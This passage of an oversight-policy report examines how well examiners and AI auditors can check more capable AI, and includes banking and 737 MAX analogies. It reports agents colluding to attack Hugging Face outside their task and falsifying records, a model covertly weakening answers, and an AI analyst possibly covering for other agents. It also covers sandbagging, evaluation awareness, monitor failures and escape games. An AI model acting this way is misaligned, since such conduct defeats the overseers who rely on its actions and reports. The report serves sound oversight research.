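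Benchmarks like AuditBench need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before trying out a new auditing method. Only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour, meaning they showed it more than half the time on prompts designed to trigger it and much more often than an ordinary model did. The new method worked on all seven. An auditor can hardly find a behaviour that a model rarely shows, so some audits may appear to fail because the behaviour wasn't successfully planted. However, the screening compared the models with Qwen3-14B, while AuditBench's main results come from larger Llama models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more than a Llama without that training did.

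### What happens as the gap widens

None of these games measured how success changes with the gap in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to do this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. In each of their games, one model is the overseer and another tries to defeat it. Each model gets separate ratings for the two roles, based on how often it wins. The overseer's chance of winning is

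*p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))*

where *G* is the overseer's rating and *H* is its opponent's. Equally rated players each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

The researchers measured each model's general ability separately, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. This let them see how much extra general ability helps each side. If it helps overseers more than their opponents, a weaker overseer has a better chance against a stronger opponent.

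The paper also considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. This narrows the gap in ability at each step, but every check has to succeed. If four independent checks each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time. The table shows the estimated success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

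| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at beating the judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better.

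These percentages are poor forecasts for a real developer. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and describing an escape in a game is much easier than carrying one out. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable-oversight protocols in production, so there is no better figure from practice.

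Engels and colleagues also allow for games in which extra ability eventually stops helping, such as noughts and crosses, where a superintelligent AI can't beat a competent player. Similarly, even a brilliant prover can't get a false step past a sound proof checker. A supervisor should look for other checks of this kind, such as whether a training computer has any physical connection to the internet.

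A weak judge can also lead to reward hacking during training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models won a judge's approval more often on school maths problems while their accuracy stayed flat. The paper examines whether the judge's ability or the gap between judge and model matters more. Within one family of models, it found weaker judges were easier to exploit. But it didn't cleanly test a judge weaker than the model being trained, the case supervisors most need to understand.

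### How oversight may get worse

The tools in these experiments depend on features of today's models that may not last. For *Loss of Oversight*, which the UK institute published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from developers, government, non-profits and universities. They conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes, and they identify more than twenty ways this could happen. For example, models might stop reasoning in readable text, store their memories in a form people can't read, or keep learning after an examiner has finished testing them.

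The institute thinks existing methods largely work well for now. Jordan Taylor, who worked on both this study and the sandbagging game, says in a personal comment that examiners can usually catch today's models when they deliberately misbehave, either by reading the models' reasoning or because the models admit it. Flaws that a model doesn't know it has are much harder to find. Developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight relies on, so an argument that a model is safe could become invalid without anyone noticing.

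Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), which makes a good test result much less informative. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a safe model always passes the test. If a dangerous model would pass only one time in ten, a pass lowers the examiner's estimate to about 1%. If a dangerous model often recognises the test and passes eight times in ten, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 8%. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the model recognises it every time.

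The experts disagreed about how serious all this will be. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes four of the disputes:

- Whether developers will move to models that reason internally instead of in text. If they do, examiners will lose one of their best sources of evidence.
- Whether watching what a model does, and blocking or undoing suspicious actions, will be enough to prevent harm. If so, examiners need less evidence about what the model is inclined to do.
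- Whether "honeypots", staged opportunities to misbehave, reveal anything meaningful about how a model would act in earnest.
- Whether a model trained to be honest with its overseers will stay honest outside training.

The gap between examiner and system can also widen because the examiner gets worse. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people lose the skill to supervise a task once AI does it for them. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, even though they had the information to catch the mistake.

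To guard against this, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can, work on it stops until somebody can. This would suit a less capable examiner fairly well, because it is easier to find out that nobody at a company understands a change than to understand the change yourself. The auditors would still need to know enough to spot a bluff. A good explanation also wouldn't show that the model is safe, since the audit doesn't require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does.

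### An experiment that would help settle it

Researchers could use repeated blind audits to measure how a gap in ability between examiner and system affects oversight. An independent body would plant problems in some models and leave others clean. Auditors of several ability levels, both people and AI systems, would examine models that exceed their own ability by different amounts. The organisers would count both false alarms and missed problems, and use new models each time. They would need to measure ability at the relevant task, such as finding security flaws, because votes on a chatbot site mostly reflect which answers people like.

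This would take many more models than the sandbagging game used. If auditors find all of 29 planted problems, the organisers can be about 95% confident that the auditors would catch at least 90% of similar ones. Each size of gap would need 58 models, 29 with planted problems and 29 clean. The first phase of the sandbagging game took 32 person-hours a model. At that rate, 58 models would take about 1,860 hours, or roughly one person's working year, and five sizes of gap would take about five person-years. Even a small supervisor could afford that work and the cost of preparing the models.

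Planted problems may not resemble those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs are easier to find, while the sandbagging team thought direct training might make its models harder to catch. The organisers should therefore include some models whose problems emerged only after their developers had tested them, ideally in incidents the auditors haven't heard about.

If auditors kept succeeding as the capability gap between them and the systems they audit grew, supervisors could keep relying on capability judgements and would have less reason to hold models back. If success fell sharply beyond a certain gap, supervisors could stop accepting a clean audit from anyone further behind than that as evidence of safety.

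## Can a supervisor trust an AI tool made by a firm it supervises?

A supervisor that uses AI to examine AI may have to get its best tools from the firms it supervises. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium website, compares this arrangement to credit ratings before 2008. The rated firms paid for the ratings and supplied much of the information behind them, and regulators used the ratings in place of their own judgement.

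A supervisor has four separate things to worry about:

- The maker could shape the tool, for example by training it to play down faults in the maker's other models.
- The tool may favour its own kind, even if nobody intended it to.
- The tool and the system under examination may share blind spots, so the tool misses the very mistakes the system makes.
- The maker controls access, price and refusals, and so decides how much examining gets done.

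Investigators ran into several of these problems at once in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity tasks. It meant each agent to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, communicated through an improvised message board and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group.

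Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI then announced that they were its own. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading full time would have needed more than 30 years to read them all.

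The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol agents, often directing teams of other Sol agents, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and picked out a small number of excerpts for the human investigators to read. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for running the model and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

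Some of Sol's mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Some of the attacking agents had falsified small parts of their own records. When Sol searched for these cases, it found 96 but missed several more, including one by the agent that had set up the main message board. METR expects there were other errors it never caught.

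The investigators also suspected Sol of bias, because it often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised a malicious action as harmless, and Sol's account did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

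The investigators also couldn't rule out deception. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was off limits, and reading about this might have made it more inclined to cover for those agents. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Both statements are probably right, and a supervisor facing a large incident would be in the same position.

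Some findings depend on Sol much more than others. Ordinary software can count messages, and a person can confirm a quotation, but the account of the agents' motives is weaker. METR reports that in the cases it saw, agents that wanted to falsify their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. This fairly reassuring conclusion relies on excerpts that Sol helped to choose, and Sol may have chosen charitably.

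### Access, price and refusals

OpenAI gave the investigators generous access but controlled all of it. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards hindered their work until the company supplied a version without them. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could run Sol, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. METR could not question the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down and closed it to its own researchers too.

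The cost would also matter if the supervisor had to pay it. Spending $400,000 every six days for a year at each of five developers would come to about $120 million, more than the draft House bill implies for all of CAISI. Routine supervision would need far less than a major investigation, but a developer that set the tool's price could still affect how often examiners used it.

Hugging Face had more trouble than METR when it wanted AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2,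 an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attackers' data or the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that GLM-5.2 is Chinese. An American supervisor might find it awkward to rely on a Chinese model, but American ones may be unavailable at a bad moment. Governments, as well as companies, can cut off access. In June, a new federal review regime temporarily took down Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to MINT Lab (2026). The cybersecurity training organisation SANS concluded that a government can now switch off an organisation's most capable model overnight. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricted military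 agencies and defence contractors from using its products. A public supervisor could lose its best tool because of a dispute unrelated to supervision.

### A tool that holds back without saying so

An examiner can see when an AI tool refuses a request, but may not notice when it deliberately weakens an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker answers to requests it detected as being about advanced AI development, such as how to build the systems that train large models, and didn't tell users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anyone who read the document knew that the policy existed, but not which answers it had weakened.

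After a day of angry criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it in place. Fable now tells users when it passes such a request to a weaker model, or gives a reason for refusing it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants to stop competitors and foreign adversaries from using its models to catch up.

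The episode shows that a developer can weaken a model on one subject while leaving it excellent at nearly everything else. An examiner who asked Fable to explain how a rival company trained its models could easily have been part of the 0.03%, and might have taken a poor answer as a sign that there was little to find. Anthropic wasn't trying to mislead a supervisor, and there is no public evidence that any developer has built a tool to do so.

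### How well AI auditors do

Motives aside, a supervisor needs to know how often an AI auditor is right. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested this with MALT, METR's collection of logs from frontier models working on its benchmarks. People had already labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour. The auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

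An auditor can catch more misbehaviour if it is allowed to raise more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, or one innocent log in 20, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. They did much better than the UK institute's blue team in its sandbagging game, perhaps because these logs include the models' reasoning. But most of the sandbagging was artificial. Somebody had told the model to underperform and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning, so real cases may look different.

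Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label any of the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's original wording so that the results would be comparable.

An auditor that catches 80% of misbehaviour can still raise mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a supervisor collects one million transcripts, and one in a thousand shows misbehaviour. The auditor catches 800 of the 1,000 bad transcripts, but it also flags 5% of the 999,000 innocent ones, or 49,950. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of misbehaviour.

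| Share of transcripts that are bad | Bad ones caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

One person spending 15 minutes on each of the 50,750 flags in the third row would need about six years to check them all. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08% without the auditor missing any more bad transcripts.

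Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where somebody must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. This seems right when misbehaviour is common, but when it is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. In the one-in-a-thousand example, if the true false-alarm rate were 5.1% and the supervisor assumed 5%, it would estimate that more than two transcripts in a thousand were bad.

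A second auditor could help. If it had the same error rates and checked only the flagged transcripts, it would keep 640 of the 800 bad ones and about 2,500 of the false alarms, so one flag in five would be right instead of one in 63. But this assumes the two auditors make their mistakes independently, and a second auditor that made the same mistakes as the first would add nothing.

### Making the same mistakes

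*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when different companies had made them.

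After controlling for other characteristics, the researchers found that having the same maker raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points on those questions and about seven on another set. A supervisor that switched to a rival firm's model would therefore avoid only a small part of the overlap in errors.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark one another's answers. The judging models overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they had got the question wrong themselves. An examiner's tool that is less capable than the system it examines may therefore reject sound work and miss errors that it shares with the system.

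The overlap in models' errors may be growing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one good forecaster tends to surprise the others. Exam questions and forecasts are also not much like transcripts of an agent at work, so AI auditors might overlap less, or more, in the misbehaviour they miss.

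### Favouring their own kind

An AI judge may also give higher marks to models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 others without giving the judges the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which needed no judge, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain this pattern.

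This kind of bias is easy to confuse with quality, since a model may favour answers from its own family because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. It compared how answers from each of four families of open-weight models did with their own family's judge and with the other three. Answers from the Yi family, for example, received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. All four judges favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

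The judges seem to have preferred text that was predictable to them. When the researchers allowed for this, the measured favouritism fell by 61%. But the judges were also unreliable, and in 55% of the comparisons their choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

These models were fairly old and small, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond about child safety, used frontier models as judges and found no strong evidence that they judged models from their own families more leniently. But *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites research in which stronger reasoning models showed larger judging biases than weaker ones. A supervisor shouldn't assume that better models will fix the problem.

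The largest effect appears when a model reviews something it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes, which appeared either in the model's own earlier turns or in a new conversation. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it seemed to be their own. In one experiment, this made them five times more likely to approve a code change that had been written under the influence of malicious instructions hidden in the files. Only telling a model that it had written something made little difference.

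An examiner can avoid most of this by starting a new conversation for every review. But a developer's own agents may check their work as they go, so the examiner should ask how the developer ran its reviews before relying on them. Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers often test their monitors on examples that other models or people wrote. A monitor that does well on those may do much worse when it judges its own actions.

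None of this establishes why Sol was charitable to the agents at OpenAI. Most of them ran on another OpenAI model, so Sol may have favoured them because they shared its developer. Sol may also accept whatever account it reads in a transcript, in which case a rival's model might do the same. Only comparing Sol with a rival's model on the same transcripts could distinguish the two explanations.

### What a supervisor can do

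A supervisor can examine each developer with a rival's model. This deals well with the worry that a developer has shaped the tool used to examine it, since OpenAI can't train Claude to overlook OpenAI's faults. It should also reduce favouritism. A rival might want its tool to be too harsh, but this is the safer error because people can check an accusation. But rivals' models still share many mistakes. *Chain-of-Models* proposes that a second model audit the first one's reasoning as well as its verdict. This might catch a bad argument that leads to a plausible answer, though the second model could accept the same bad argument.

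Secrecy is another obstacle. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 short excerpts of its agents' original reasoning, so it would be unlikely to send 1,300 full transcripts to Anthropic. The supervisor would need to run the tool on computers that neither company controlled.

Publicly owned computing would provide these and would also prevent a developer from watching what examiners ask, slowing them down or cutting them off. Hugging Face advises organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it, which is good advice for supervisors too. For now that mostly means an open-weight model, because developers don't hand over the weights of their best models. A law could require developers to install copies of those models in a secure public facility, though this would increase the risk of theft.

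Even open-weight models may become harder to get. In July, the researcher Nathan Lambert predicted that Washington would ban or indefinitely delay open models clearly stronger than the best then available, and that the next such model would probably come from China. A supervisor also can't trust a model just because it runs on the supervisor's own computer. A Chinese or American developer could have shaped the model, and the auditing games show how hard it is to find behaviour that somebody has hidden.

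A supervisor should also insist on a fixed version of any model it uses. Anthropic changed Fable's restrictions within days, and test results are little guide to how a tool will behave later if its maker can alter it in the meantime. A fixed version also stops the maker from adjusting the tool once it knows what the supervisor is investigating. But it doesn't remove faults that were there from the start, and it soon becomes outdated. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol in August, and by October Hall and Thompson were using GPT-6 Astra. The supervisor has to repeat its tests each time it changes models.

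Those tests should use seeded cases, the same kind of planted transcripts examiners could use in a drill for a developer's monitor. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and subject, since a tool may do well on one developer's models and badly on another's. If a tool catches 80 of 100 seeded cases, its true success rate on similar cases is probably between about 71% and 87%. The supervisor should also include innocent transcripts to measure false alarms, and run the test where the tool's maker can't see it. The seeded cases will resemble only misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of, and the tool might recognise them as a test.

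People also need to read some of the material themselves, because adding more AI judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. This is close to what METR saw with Sol. Examiners could pick 50 of the tool's summaries at random, write their own from the original records and compare the two. If the tool's summaries were regularly more favourable, the examiners would know to distrust the rest.

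Human sampling is much worse at finding rare cases the tool has missed. In the example of a million transcripts, the auditor missed 200 bad ones among the about 949,000 it passed. People would have to read around 14,000 of these at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. METR also found spot checks difficult, because the agents' messages and Sol's reports were hard to understand without a lot of context.

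The remedies work better together. A supervisor could run fixed versions of two developers' models and an open-weight one on publicly owned computers, test all three with seeded cases, and have people check a sample of the results. This would protect it fairly well against a maker that shaped the tool or cut off access, somewhat against favouritism, and not much against blind spots that all the models share.

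### Swapping the auditors

Researchers could measure most of this directly. They would collect transcripts of confirmed misbehaviour from each of the five or so frontier developers and have every developer's best model audit all of them. Following Awuni and colleagues' method, they would then compare how well different auditors did on the same developer's transcripts. If OpenAI's model caught 70% of the misbehaviour in OpenAI's transcripts and its rivals caught 80%, a supervisor would know that using OpenAI's own model meant missing 30% of the misbehaviour instead of 20%. About 300 such transcripts from each developer should usually be enough to detect a difference of that size. Hall and Thompson are starting to study how well models audit others from the same company.

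The researchers should also publish which cases each auditor missed. If auditors from different companies miss different cases, a supervisor should buy several. If they mostly miss the same ones, the supervisor would do better to spend the money on human specialists, or on evidence that doesn't depend on reading transcripts.

An auditor that covers for other models only when it thinks the case is real could still pass such a test, so the researchers should include records from real incidents. The Hugging Face transcripts would be a good place to start. A rival's model, an open-weight model and a team of people given several months could each review the records Sol analysed, without seeing its conclusions. If they described the agents' motives in the same way, METR's account would be much better supported. If they all found deception that Sol had left out, supervisors would have a strong reason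 not to use a model to investigate its own maker. OpenAI would have to agree to this, unless a supervisor had the power to require it.

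## Do sound procedures produce safe systems?

An examiner who checks a developer's procedures depends less on AI tools that may misread transcripts. But checking procedures is worthwhile only if firms that follow good ones cause less harm. AI is too new to provide much evidence of this, so most of it comes from banks, aircraft makers and factories, whose regulators have relied on firms' own procedures for decades.

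### Banks' estimates of their own risk

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees international rules on how much a bank needs. For a loan, the basic minimum is

*required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan*

Under the first Basel rules, the risk weight for ordinary business loans was 100%, so a $100 million loan needed $8 million of capital however safe the borrower was. The second version, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the weight from their own estimates, above all the probability that the borrower would default within a year. In an example from *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), cutting the estimated probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the weight from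 90% to 75%. On a $100 million loan, the bank would need $6 million of capital instead of $7.2 million.

A German bank had to show that it had used a model for at least three years, and the supervisor examined the model before approving it. The bank then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if defaults didn't match the predictions. Being this thorough would be an achievement for an AI supervisor. The process also took a lot of work, because many banks had more than 100 models, which together had thousands of parameters.

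Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested how accurate the approved models were. Their sample covered 1,603 German banks, of which 45 used their own models. Supervisors approved these models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. A company could have one kind of loan from one bank and the other kind from another. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one of them could reduce its required capital by giving a lower estimate.

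For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower when the estimates affected capital, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. The loans were no safer, since losses on them were similar or higher. Interest rates were also similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew how risky the loans were. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have added €34.7 billion, or 76%, to the capital required for these loans.

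An examiner looking for falsified records would probably have found none. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate hardly changed. The largest errors were on loans that banks made after the reform, and understatement was worse where the rules gave banks more discretion. Behn and colleagues think banks used the freedom the rules allowed them, and say their paper is not about outright fraud.

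The same banks did not understate risk on loans where the estimate had no consequences for them. Their staff could evidently produce reasonable estimates, so more training or validation might not have helped much. The interest rates were a better guide to risk because the bank lost money if it set them too low. An examiner reviewing an AI developer could look for similar figures, such as the risk estimates a security team uses when it asks for a larger budget, and compare them with the estimates in the company's safety case.

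### The banks with the most to gain

Plosser and Santos studied loans that several banks had made jointly to one borrower. Their sample covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans and credit lines in the United States between 2010 and 2013. For each loan or credit line, they compared each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability with the median estimate. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

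Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its risk estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached one percentage point, which is large compared with the typical estimate of 0.7%. The bias was smaller for publicly listed borrowers, because outsiders have more information to check against the bank's estimate. Plosser and Santos could not tell which bank was right about a borrower, but they found that the disagreements favoured the banks that most needed to save capital.

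Some banks also underestimated what they could lose by trading. The rules let a bank report the daily loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and part of its capital requirement is based on this figure. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often actual losses exceeded this figure, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013.

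With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate bank should exceed its figure 0.63 times a quarter. The average was close to this, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in the calm years from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 in the crisis years from 2007 to 2009. After a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varied), the bank exceeded its figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. The reports were least reliable when supervisors most needed them, because this effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

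Outdated models could explain some of this, since banks rarely foresee a crisis. But the penalties seem to have mattered too. A bank whose losses exceeded its figure five times in a year faced closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. Banks that had just reached this threshold exceeded their figures almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that these banks already faced much of the penalty for being caught, so they had less to lose by understating their risk again. An AI supervisor could create the same problem with a fixed fine for poor monitoring, because a company that had already paid it would have little reason to improve.

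### What the Basel Committee changed

The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) announced an "output floor". A bank using its own models must count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that a standard formula would give. If the formula gives $100 billion, the bank must count at least $72.5 billion, even if its own models give less. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model.

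The reforms also stopped banks from using their own models for some purposes. Banks must use a standard formula for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and failed computer systems. For loans to large and mid-sized companies and to other banks, they can no longer use the most advanced approach, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel III finally finalized*. They may still estimate how likely these borrowers are to default, subject to a minimum, but not how much the bank would lose if they did. Third World Network lists the reasons for such limits, including excessive complexity and the difficulty of modelling some kinds of asset reliably.

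American regulators want to go further. A proposal from March would stop the largest banks from using internal models to set their capital requirements under the main risk-based rules (Orrick, 2026). Michelle Bowman expects the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of December (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). Britain intends to keep some internal models. It plans to apply most of the Basel III package from January 2027 and the internal-model part of the trading rules a year later (Eurofi, 2025, *Divergent global implementation of Basel III*).

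The Basel Committee was especially wary of models for loans that rarely default, since banks have few defaults to learn from. AI developers have even less data for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. If bank supervisors won't fully rely on a bank's own figures for lending to large companies, an AI supervisor should be at least as reluctant to let a developer's safety case determine that developer's obligations.

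An AI supervisor could set a similar floor. A convincing safety case might let a developer relax some controls, but every model above a certain level of capability would stay isolated during training, however strong the safety case. But simple rules can also encourage risk. Critics of the first Basel rules complained that banks chose the riskiest loans in each category because these paid more interest and needed no extra capital. A floor for AI would likewise give developers no reward for being safer than it required.

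### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new design. Under a programme that dates from 2005, it authorises manufacturers to have their own employees do much of this work. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. Boeing paid and managed them, but they acted for the FAA when they confirmed that a part met its rules. The FAA was supposed to keep the newest and riskiest questions for itself.

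This works only if the FAA knows which questions those are. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made MCAS work at lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

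An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification in 2019 found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. Boeing's certification documents had not presented the software as one complete function. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need.

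A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds if the software activated by mistake. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and did not report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The aircraft had complied with the FAA's rules, which the committee took as evidence that the certification system was flawed.

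An examiner could have caught part of this by checking the process. Comparing the safety assessments with the final software would have shown that Boeing had made the software more powerful without properly reassessing it. That comparison doesn't take exceptional expertise in aeronautics, but someone has to single out this software from the thousands of parts in an airliner, and the FAA had left itself poorly placed to do that.

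Still, the 737 MAX doesn't show that delegation always fails. Between February 2009 and April 2018, when manufacturers were doing much of the FAA's checking, no passenger died in an accident on an American airline. Pilot training and air traffic control explain much of that record, but manufacturers' employees probably also did well at checking familiar parts against long-established rules. With the 737 MAX, the arrangement broke down over something new. Much more of a frontier AI system is new, so a supervisor that delegates checks to the developer's staff should expect more trouble than the FAA usually had.

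### Where process rules have worked

The American food-safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe have a more encouraging record. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the main bacterial infections from food fell by about 23% between 1996 and 2001, when meat and poultry plants adopted their new plans. Other things changed in those years, so the plans can't be credited with the whole improvement.

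As well as requiring plans, the meat rules set a maximum rate of salmonella, which government inspectors checked by testing samples. A plant with perfect paperwork could therefore still fail if its meat was contaminated. The limit became harder to enforce in 2001, when a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not stop a plant from operating merely because it had failed these tests, since the salmonella might have arrived with the raw meat.

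Environmental rules provide a better comparison because some American states adopted them and others did not. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) uses data on about 31,000 factories. Fourteen states had required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere and were more likely to take steps to avoid creating pollution. Some of the laws, including the one in Massachusetts, did not require factories to carry out their plans.

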